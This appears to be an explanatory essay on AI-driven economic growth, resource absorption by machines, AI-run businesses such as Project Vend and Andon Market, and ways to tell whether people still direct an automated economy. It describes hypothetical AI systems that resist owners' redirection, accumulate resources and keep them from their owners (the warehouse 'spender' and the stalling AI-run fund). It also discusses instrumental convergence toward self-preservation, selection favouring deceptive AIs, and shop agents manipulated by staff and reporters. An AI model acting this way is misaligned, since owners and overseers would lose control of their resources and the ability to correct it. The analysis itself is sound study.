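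If AI systems do all the research while production still needs people, a 1 percent improvement in technology yields 1 percent more output and so 1 percent more computers for research. With a return of one third, those computers improve technology by another third of a percent. Each further round adds a third as much as the one before, so the total improvement comes to 1.5 percent. In this model, technology without automated research grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth, and automated research raises that to a half. With a constant population, exponential growth would eventually end.

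If the research return were above 1, each round would add more than the one before, and growth would accelerate even though production still needed people. Trammell and Korinek discuss several reasons why the return might be higher for AI. One is that the average researcher in a field becomes less able as the field hires more people, whereas a laboratory can run any number of copies of its best AI system. Correcting for this decline in ability raises the estimated return to three fifths. The return appears to be about 5 in semiconductors, if the industry has not borrowed much from progress elsewhere, and also appears to be above 1 in AI software. But these are single industries, and many others improve more slowly.

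Even a vast number of AI researchers could face other limits. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so adding researchers eventually stops helping. Some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so research also depends on the pace of the wider economy. Firms might also fund less research, because an invention that becomes obsolete within weeks may not repay its cost.

A temporary burst of progress could still matter. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so automated research could grow a lot before it strained the economy. That research might produce machines that can do all the work in production. If machines did both research and production, the research return in Trammell and Korinek's model would no longer have to exceed 1, only the share of income that goes to fixed resources. A return of one third is well above a 5 percent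 share. Output in the model then becomes infinite at a finite date, so in practice one of the assumptions would fail before then.

Restrepo's model also automates science but produces no such explosion. In it, technology can keep advancing exponentially even if the population shrinks, at a rate that depends on how fast computing power grows. The results differ partly because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Trammell and Korinek let higher output pay for more of it.

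### Estimates for a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson made an early estimate. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), starts from a standard growth model and adds computers, which at first only assist people and later become cheap enough to replace them. Long-run growth in the model is

(*g<sub>A</sub>* + α*n* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *g<sub>A</sub>* is general technical progress (1 percent a year), *n* is population growth (1.5 percent) and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 percent, a halving every two years). The shares α, β and γ measure how much labour, other capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson sets them at 25, 50 and 2 percent, which gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. When computers can do all human work, labour's 25 percent passes to them, so α falls to 0 and γ rises to 27 percent. Growth then jumps to 45 percent,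 a doubling every 18 months. Most of the increase comes from the fact that the input which is getting cheaper fastest now does a quarter of the economy's work.

If people kept a few jobs, worth 5 percent of output, the doubling time would be 27 months. The model ignores wear and assumes that new machines are available instantly, both of which make growth look faster. In the model, the number of machine intelligences grows faster than output, so output per intelligence falls. Human incomes could still rise quickly if people kept a constant fraction of the capital. To support such high rates, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and no such change has occurred. Trammell and Korinek find no sign in the statistics that growth is rising or that machines in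 general have begun to replace labour instead of assisting it.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated the maximum growth rate from data on how American industries make things. His *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026, uses government input-output tables for 398 sectors. For each sector, the tables and related data show what it buys to produce a dollar of output, what equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast these wear out. With no consumption or exports, every good must satisfy

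output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + *g* × capital in use

where *g* is the growth rate. Binder calculates the mix of industries that makes *g* as large as possible, which is von Neumann's problem with real data.

If labour were free and factories ran around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, *g* would be 0.85 a year, a doubling in about ten months. (Binder's rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.59, for example, means 80 percent growth over twelve months.) He argues that robots and computing would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Including the costs of robots and computing lowers the rate to 0.79.

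In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5 percent of output today to about 20 percent, and machinery from 1 to 17 percent, while robot manufacturing and data centres together would make up only about 2 percent. Using coarser data for other industrial countries, Binder finds somewhat slower growth, with doubling times of about 1.8 years in Germany and one year in France.

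In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) similarly finds, with 402 industries, that physical output could double roughly every year. He adds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change this. His earlier tables suggest a larger effect. When robot bodies and computing needs cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18.

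These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries, which would take time. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier stage in which AI systems direct human workers. They argue that more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology.

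RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) estimates much lower average growth. It compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI systems can replace workers and researchers and can multiply. Sytsma simulates both from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, varying the uncertain quantities. Agent World grows by an average of 5.8 percent a year and Tool World by 2.0 percent, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap is lower, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World.

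Sytsma's figure differs from Binder's partly because they assume different levels of investment in AI. For his maximum, Binder assumes that owners reinvest everything in the industries that help machines multiply. Sytsma assumes that society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on new computing hardware. He also averages over 20 years, including the slow start. His results vary between runs mainly with this investment rate and the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing can support. Where AI systems make up at least 90 percent of researchers, growth in 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World.

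### What would slow it down

Economists who expect much slower growth often point to weak links, meaning tasks that everything else depends on. In a simple example, all production requires 20 equally demanding tasks, with people spread evenly across them. If machines take over 10 of the tasks at no cost, the people move to the other 10, and output doubles. If machines take over 19, everyone works on the last task, and output is 20 times its original level. If machines take over one task every five years, the first doubling takes 50 years, or growth of about 1.4 percent a year, but going from 18 tasks to 19 doubles output in only five years. Automation can therefore have little effect on growth for decades and then a very large one.

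In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a model of this kind to the American economy. They find that, in any given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, such as deciding which hypothesis to test.

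The effect over the coming decades depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's paper as projecting that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

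Binder accepts the arithmetic of weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, which is not long to solve what may be the hardest problems in automation, even with 20 times the resources. If nobody solved them, growth would fall back to a rate set by the number of human workers and their productivity. Binder also argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, and on this point he and the economists seem to disagree less than one would expect from their numbers.

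The objection is weaker for an economy that does not serve people. Childcare, religious services and live sport may need humans indefinitely, because many customers want a human to provide them. These services limit how fast people's living standards can rise, but an economy of machines would not need them. Trammell and Korinek note that machines could multiply quickly even if labour still held back the production of consumer goods. Growth without human consumption requires only that machines take over every task in making and running machines, such as mining, chipmaking, construction and repairs.

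Binder calculated a rate for most of the physical obstacles. The table adds these obstacles one at a time, for factories that run around the clock except for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
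| Equipment waits 1 month and buildings 6 months before use | 0.59 | 1.2 years |

Construction time slows growth more when the economy is growing fast. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years could otherwise have more than quadrupled. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so their average wait is about half the building time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If buildings took two years and equipment waited three months, the annual growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.57, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If buildings took four years and equipment waited six months, the rate would be 0.46, and the economy would still double every 18 months.

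Energy is a bigger problem than metals in these figures. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to nuclear power would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and solar power with batteries would lower it to 0.45, at the costs Binder projects for 2030.

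For metals, Binder estimates a reduction of only about 0.02 over the first several doublings, since mining is a small part of the economy. Copper could become a harder limit later. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. By the time the economy is ten times its current size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 percent copper. Somewhere around 0.1 percent, copper stops forming separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would have to be thicker. Binder's method may miss other shortages because it uses sector averages, which can obscure the need for a specialised product that only a few firms know how to make.

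Binder gives no rate for regulation, but some rules would work like the obstacles he models. If inspections kept every new building empty for two years, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. Limiting factories to their current shifts would lower it to 0.72, provided no machine stood idle during those hours. A ban would reduce the rate to zero wherever governments could enforce it. Binder thinks bans would fail because some country would allow an automated economy, since the profits would be enormous and it could be built almost anywhere. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's notes to an interview with him, lists the similar claim that competition makes restraint unstable. Countries that supply advanced chips and machine tools could still slow others for some years by refusing to export them.

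### Saving and goals

The rates in the table assume that nobody consumes anything. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a formula that economists associate with Frank Ramsey, who studied how much a society should save. If people save so as to get the most satisfaction over time, growth is

(maximum growth rate − δ) / η

where δ measures how strongly people prefer the present to the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. With a maximum rate of 0.59, δ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, growth would be about 0.33. Binder's own illustration gives 0.32, a doubling every 2.2 years. Over ten years, an economy growing at 0.32 would become about 25 times as large, while one that reinvested everything would become about 365 times as large.

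This is the only place where anyone's wants affect the growth rate. The other quantities describe technology and resources: how many machines a machine can build, how fast machines wear out, how much income goes to land, and how much an extra researcher adds. In the fixed-factor formula, even saving affects only the size of the economy at any given time, not its long-run growth rate.

Sytsma assumes that the AI systems in Agent World are safe and do what people want, and he acknowledges that their work might not benefit people if the systems' interests diverged from ours. His production equations do not depend on that assumption, so the model would predict the same GDP without it if the systems invested at the same rate and worked equally well.

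An economy's saving rate is little evidence of whether people or AI systems direct it, because patient people and AI systems can reinvest the same share of output. If AI systems spent half of their output each year on proving theorems, their economy would grow no faster than one in which people consumed half.

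## AI systems as tools, delegates and spenders

Whether an economy is machine-directed depends on whose purposes its spending serves. An AI system can be involved in spending as a tool, a delegate or a spender in its own right.

Suppose Maria owns a warehouse business that stores and ships goods for online shops. An AI system is a tool if it forecasts deliveries and plans forklift routes while a manager decides whether to buy another forklift. It becomes a delegate if Maria gives it access to the company's bank account and tells it to run the business. It then buys forklifts, rents trucks and sets prices, but it spends her money for her purposes. It is a spender in its own right if it uses the company's resources for goals she does not share and she cannot, in practice, redirect those resources.

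The difference between a delegate and a spender would show if Maria decided to close the warehouse and build a school.

| Role | Who chooses the purchases | Whose goals they serve | What happens when Maria wants to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The manager | Maria's | The manager sells the forklifts |
| Delegate | The AI system | Maria's | The AI system sells the forklifts and pays her |
| Spender | The AI system | Its own | The AI system goes on buying forklifts |

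A system that buys 50 forklifts too many is still a delegate, though a bad one, as long as Maria can make it stop. A system that would rather expand than close is not a spender either if it loses all its money when she freezes the account. A system can also be both: if it puts 2 percent of revenue into computers that she knows nothing about, it is a spender for that 2 percent and a delegate for the rest. And if Maria dies after telling a delegate to expand forever, and nobody can change the instruction, it becomes a spender without any change in its software.

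An AI system can have goals without having feelings. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an introduction to the work of the economist Anton Korinek, defines an intelligent agent as a computer system that behaves autonomously, senses and acts on its surroundings, and is driven by goals. A chess program has a goal in this sense because its moves tend towards winning.

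### Korinek's symmetric framework

Economists usually treat people as agents who have preferences, consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that receive investment and supply capital services. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) drops this distinction. Korinek imagines a visitor from another galaxy who watches people constantly checking little black boxes and cannot tell whether the people or the boxes are in control.

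In his framework, humans and machines are both "entities" with the same four properties. They absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. They supply inputs to production. They behave in ways that an economist can describe as if they had preferences. And their numbers change according to a growth function:

*N*′ = *G*(*x*) × *N*

Here *N* is the number of entities of one type, *N*′ is the number in the next period and *x* is the amount each one absorbs. If *G* is 1.1, the number grows by 10 percent per period. At the level of *x* that Korinek calls subsistence, *G* is exactly 1 and the number stays the same. Humans and machines together absorb everything the economy produces.

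Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied this to the American accounts for 2018. He counted consumption, 68 percent of GDP, as human absorption and investment, 18 percent, as machine absorption, with government spending shared between them. He thought this severely understated the machines' share, because most of what they use up counts as a running cost. In one respect the method overstates their share, since investment includes new houses, which people live in.

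How many people and machines can an economy sustain together? Korinek calls the set of all such combinations the absorption frontier. An example in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, combines work with a fixed factor such as land:

*Y* = *T*<sup>α</sup> (*A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub>* + *A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>*)<sup>1−α</sup>

*Y* is output, *T* is land and α is land's share of income. *L<sub>h</sub>* and *L<sub>m</sub>* are the numbers of people and machines, and *A<sub>h</sub>* and *A<sub>m</sub>* measure how much work each person and each machine does. In this example, land's share is one half and there is enough land to sustain 100 people without machines. Each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output per period to keep going.

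| Machines | People, if a machine does the work of 1 person | People, if a machine does the work of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 33 | 133 |
| 100 | 0 | 130 |
| 200 | – | 100 |
| 400 | – | 0 |

In the middle column, every machine takes the place of a person. Because land is limited, an extra worker, human or machine, adds only half a unit to output. A machine absorbs a whole unit, so each one leaves less for people. In the right-hand column, the first machine adds 2 units and absorbs 1, which leaves more for people. Each added machine continues to increase the amount left for people until there are about 67. Beyond that point, each one adds less than it absorbs, so the amount left for people falls.

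The threshold between competing and supporting machines is the point where an extra machine adds exactly what it absorbs. People gain from having some machines if

(1 − α) × *A<sub>m</sub>* / *s<sub>m</sub>* > *A<sub>h</sub>* / *s<sub>h</sub>*

where *s<sub>m</sub>* and *s<sub>h</sub>* are the subsistence needs of a machine and a person. With land's share at one half, a machine has to do more than twice as much work as a person for each unit it absorbs. If land's share were 5 percent, about 5 percent more work would be enough.

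The 133 people at the best point for humans earn only 33 units by working and receive another 100 as rent on the land. The machines get just enough to maintain themselves, which Korinek says could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". If the machines owned the land instead, each person would earn a wage of a quarter of a unit but need a whole unit to live. The economy would then move to the bottom row, with 400 machines and no people.

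Ownership matters more as machines improve. If a machine did the work of 16 people, the land could sustain about 427 people as long as people still owned all of it, but the wage at that point would be only about 0.06.

Korinek compares this with the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued that population keeps growing until food runs short. Machines that multiply need land and energy, and they could bid up the price of both until people can no longer afford either. The Darden School of Business describes a paper by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on two versions of this future. Either the richest people enhance themselves until they are in effect a separate species, or superintelligent machines separate themselves from humanity. In both, most people end up below subsistence because they cannot compete for scarce resources.

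According to Korinek, if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and population tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the income from scarce resources, leaving machines only their upkeep. The second is that machines need none of the scarce resources that go into human goods. The third is that machines depend on something only human labour can make. His policy proposals, such as reserving some resources for people, are meant to bring about conditions like these.

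The population forecast is the weaker part of the theory. People in rich countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose, so the human population probably would not follow the growth function. The argument about ownership, that only people with land can live well while wages collapse, does not depend on that assumption.

The frontier also includes points with no people. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, and he rejects the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand. The steel and robot firms, likewise, have no household customers. He adds that a system can absorb resources without being conscious. A data centre, for example, uses the same electricity whether or not anything in it is conscious.

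However, a machine can absorb resources without controlling how they are spent. The forklifts in Maria's warehouse absorb electricity and spare parts whether they are tools, delegates or spenders. An economy could have 200 machines and 100 people because machines have taken control of the land, or because its people want a great deal of computing. Korinek treats a position on the frontier as a matter of who commands resources, but we can't tell that from the numbers of people and machines.

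### Goals that people do not share

An AI system could acquire an unwanted goal by mistake in training. Suppose a developer trains Maria's system in warehouses where customers are always satisfied when the shelves are full. The developer rewards customer satisfaction, but the system may have learned to keep the shelves full. Both goals lead to the same decisions in training, but when demand falls, a system that learned to keep the shelves full will go on stocking goods that nobody wants.

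A system can also learn exactly what its owner asked for and still have a goal she does not share. Maria might tell it to maximise profit because she wants to pay for a school. Profit is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. When she tries to withdraw the money, a system that pursues only future profit has a reason to object, because money spent on a school can no longer earn anything for the company.

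The machines that happen to spread most could also come to dominate even if no system has a goal of expansion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways in which AI could cause disaster, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants multiply faster than others. Two brands of warehouse software could meet all three. If each starts with 100 copies, and one spreads by 20 percent a year and the other by 10 percent, the faster one makes up 85 percent of all copies after 20 years. That brand might have spread faster because it served customers better, or because it recommended more warehouses than they needed.

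Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI systems that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, and that the same could be true of AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, a case Boudry repeated for general readers in Quillette (2026). Dog breeders, for example, choose which dogs reproduce, and the result is often a tamer animal. If companies choose well which AI systems to copy, selection could similarly make the systems more obedient. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where AI systems make the copies themselves or where buyers cannot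 tell what they are getting.

Resources usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Keeping shelves full requires stock, raising profits requires capital and proving more theorems requires computers. Korinek cites the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this idea, known as instrumental convergence. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent entity will try to preserve itself, improve itself and accumulate resources without limit, whatever its final goal. This does not hold for every goal. A system that only has to ship today's parcels by six o'clock has no use for a second warehouse next year. The argument works best for goals that can always be pursued further and that extend far into the future, and many business targets fit that description.

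The argument also assumes that a system has a goal and sticks to it, which may not be true of present AI systems. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), versions of the company's AI model Claude ran a small office shop. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, the system announced a plan to get rid of discount codes but was offering them again within days. A system that changes course this quickly might waste a lot of money, but it would be unlikely to build an economy of its own.

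That is reassuring for now, but businesses want delegates that can work towards the same target for months, so developers have a commercial reason to make AI systems more consistent. Selection can also occur even if no single system is consistent, as long as some kinds of software keep producing more copies than others.

### When machines copy their own software

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether ordinary market forces would stop such software from spreading. In their model, firms use machines and electricity to make more machines and consumer goods. The supply of electricity is fixed. Software in each machine controls how its output is divided between the two. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* copies of itself, all with the same software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods.

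People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one. They cannot rewrite the software.

Suppose a normal machine can make 1.5 units of output each round with its share of electricity. Machines last only one round, so it makes one machine to replace itself and half a unit of consumer goods. Machines and consumer goods both sell for 1 per unit. Competition drives profits to zero, so the electricity costs 0.5. A copying error then produces a few altered machines that each make 1.2 copies of themselves and only 0.3 units of consumer goods.

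If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for altered machines. A firm that runs one earns 0.3 from consumer goods and pays 0.5 for electricity, so it leaves the machine off, and the altered type dies out. If altered machines sold for as much as normal ones, identifying them would not stop them from spreading.

If buyers cannot read the software at all, every machine sells for 1. A firm with an altered machine earns 1.2 from machines and 0.3 from consumer goods, the same 1.5 total as every other firm. It has no reason to switch the machine off, and the number of altered machines grows by 20 percent every round. The model then has only one stable outcome, in which people consume nothing and machines produce only machines.

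Ely and Szentes consider the case in between the most realistic. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some error, so they easily spot large alterations and miss small ones. Ely and Szentes prove that consumption still falls to zero in the only stable outcome, however small the error is.

For example, suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers scrap all of a machine's copies if the reading is higher than a normal machine could produce. They catch a machine that makes 1.05 copies in one round out of eight, so its line shrinks, since 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. They catch a machine that makes 1.01 copies in only one round out of 200, so its line grows, since 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005.

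But it grows very slowly. Its numbers double about every 140 rounds, and no other alteration would spread much faster under such strict monitoring. If the readings were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds. If a round is a year, people would have plenty of time to notice. The proof shows where the economy can settle but gives no estimate of how long that would take.

The result also depends on errors becoming gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, then in one round out of 20 buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies. Its line would shrink, because 1.01 × 0.95 is about 0.96. So a small amount of uncertainty does not always stop the market from eliminating such machines.

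A more practical objection is that owners can often replace software. If every new machine came without software and its buyer installed a verified program, a copying error in one machine would not pass to its descendants. The model applies to cases where owners do not replace the software this way, perhaps because AI systems train their successors and nobody can verify the result.

If consumption did disappear, GDP could rise while net domestic product, which deducts the machines that wear out, fell. Consider an economy with 100 machines that wear out each round, 150 units of output and 50 units of consumption. If 1 percent more machines raise output by two thirds of a percent, the economy would end up with about 338 machines making 338 replacements each round. At the original prices, GDP would have more than doubled, while net domestic product would have fallen from 50 to zero. Growth would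 also have stopped, because all the electricity would go into replacing machines.

### What an AI system needs in order to spend

An AI system can send money if it has the login to a bank account or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Banks open accounts only for people and organisations they can identify, and they can freeze an account later, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet requires no identification.

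To run a warehouse, a business needs legal personality as well as a way to make payments. Legal personality is the capacity to own things, make contracts and appear in court, and both people and companies have it. A landlord wants a tenant she can sue for unpaid rent, and workers need an employer who is responsible for their wages.

The law generally treats AI systems as property, so Maria's system cannot own a forklift or sign a lease in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Maria's system can still make contracts on her company's behalf. A model law that almost every American state has adopted allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no human reviews them, and those contracts bind the people or companies that use the agents.

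The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law might already allow an AI system to control a company that has no human members. A person sets up a limited liability company with herself as its only member. She writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. Then she resigns. The company still exists, owns property and can sue.

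Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that some of these rules are defaults that the operating agreement can override. Other legal scholars doubt that a court would accept this reading, and a legislature could rule it out by adding one sentence to the law. The company would still have to deal with banks, tax offices and regulators. If the arrangement did work, the company could be the legal owner that a machine must have for its output to be counted in national accounts.

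But an AI system may not need any of this to control spending. If Maria signs whatever her system puts in front of her because she no longer understands the business, she decides very little, even though she still owns everything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI systems with rights could adapt and evolve outside human control. Denying them rights would make that harder, because the property they control would still belong to someone who could try to reclaim it, but this would not help an owner who never tried.

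### Trials of AI-run businesses

Companies have started to test how well AI systems manage money. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude chose and priced the goods sold from a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which ran the trial with Anthropic, did the physical work and played the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the system replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and, for a while, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It once claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

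In the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Making the system check prices and delivery times before answering customers was one of the most effective changes.

A second AI system, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it took over, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice.

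The shopkeeper never had full control of the money. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the shopkeeper would always check with a human before buying anything. When staff persuaded it that an employee had won an election for chief executive, the organisers had to take back control. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another version of the vending machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock. A system that people can persuade to give away its stock is unlikely to accumulate resources against their wishes.

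Andon Labs went further in April 2026 by opening a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an AI system named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive because it chooses the products and their prices. The human employees greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

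In the terms of the warehouse example, Luna is a delegate with a generous budget, although Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its "Owner". bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input but takes strategic uncertainties to "the Board".

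In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. The marketing value may explain why the shop's owners tolerate its losses.

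Those losses matter more to the question of independent spending than the mistakes that made the news. In Korinek's framework, a machine that produces less than it absorbs cannot last unless someone supports it. Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April, and Luna estimated that the shop would have to earn about $500 a day to break even. Half of that is rent, which is $7,500 a month. The original $100,000 would cover the rent alone for about 13 months. In September, Slashdot relayed a visitor's report under a headline describing a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

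Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. The AI system running it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that both businesses struggle to make a profit.

Other results were better. About 25 journalists at Fortune (2026) tried to trick an Andon Labs purchasing agent, which refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. In Project Vend, better models and tools turned regular losses in the first phase into occasional ones in the second, within a year. An AI system that reliably earned more than its upkeep could pay for its own expansion. It would no longer need money from its owners, so they would have to take action to stop it.

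## How to tell who directs an automated economy

Andon Labs could close its AI-run shop by giving up the lease, so there is little doubt about who controls it. In an economy of millions of automated firms, people would have to infer who is in control from indirect evidence. They could use a consumption test, which measures the share of output that people consume, since an economy run for people should mostly feed, house and entertain them. An ownership test would measure the human ownership share, the fraction of all productive wealth that belongs to people. A redirection test would check more directly whether resources would move if people wanted something else.

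Statisticians could estimate consumption and ownership mostly from data they already collect. The ability to redirect the economy is harder to estimate, because it depends on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise.

### Machines that outgrow consumption

Suppose machines can build more machines without workers, but consumer goods still need labour, as restaurant meals need waiters. Trammell and Korinek show that machines and consumer goods can then multiply at different rates. The stock of machines, *K*, grows at the rate *s* × *A* − *d*, as it did when machines did everything, except that *s* is now the share of machines that build other machines. The rest work alongside a fixed workforce *L* to make consumer goods *C*:

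*C* = ((1 − *s*)*K*)<sup>α</sup> *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

One percent more machines yields about α percent more consumer goods, so consumption grows α times as fast as the stock of machines. If α is one third and the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent.

In a simple example, people own all 100 machines in an economy. Eighty of them build half a machine each per year, and the other 20 help workers make consumer goods worth 100. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, so the stock gains 40, loses 10 and grows by 30 percent. The 20 machines in consumer goods earn a third of the 100, or about 1.67 each. A machine that builds machines must earn as much, or its owner would move it to consumer goods. The half machine it builds each year is therefore worth about 1.67, and a whole one costs about 3.33.

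The next table follows this economy for 20 years, with growth compounding continuously.

| Year | Consumption | New machines per year | Price of a machine | Consumption share at current prices | Consumption share at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 3.33 | 43% | 43% |
| 10 | 272 | 803 | 0.45 | 43% | 9% |
| 20 | 739 | 16,137 | 0.06 | 43% | 1.4% |

Machines become cheaper in terms of consumer goods because there are more and more of them for each worker. At current prices, people always consume 43 percent of output. At the original prices, their share almost vanishes. The consumption test therefore gives opposite results for the same economy, depending on which year's prices the statisticians use. (Measured growth would be about 21 percent a year, an average of 30 and 10 weighted by current spending.)

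People have lost nothing here. Their consumption doubles every seven years, and they could move machines from building to baking whenever they liked.

Trammell and Korinek call this a technical possibility and put it aside, because it relies on α staying constant however many machines there are. If machines could easily replace workers in consumer goods too, consumption would eventually grow about as fast as the machine stock. If machines were poor substitutes for waiters and nurses, consumption could grow only as fast as technology made those workers more productive. At the historical rate, consumption could grow at only about 2 percent a year even while the machine stock grew at 30 percent. Human owners would have little reason to sustain this expansion for long, because the extra machines would add almost nothing to their consumption. If it lasted for decades anyway, that would suggest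 someone or something wanted the machines for another purpose.

### Savers, a fund, a foundation, an arms race and a generous machine

Imagine that people own every machine in a country and live on 5 percent of their income. They reinvest the other 95 percent because they want to leave their grandchildren a fortune. If they changed their minds, they would sell some machines or order different ones.

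Now suppose an AI-run fund holds the machines on behalf of the same people. Every year, it sends them a statement showing how much their accounts have grown. Whenever someone asks for money, the fund gives a reason to delay, and nobody has been able to make it pay. The beneficiaries live on public services that amount to 5 percent of output.

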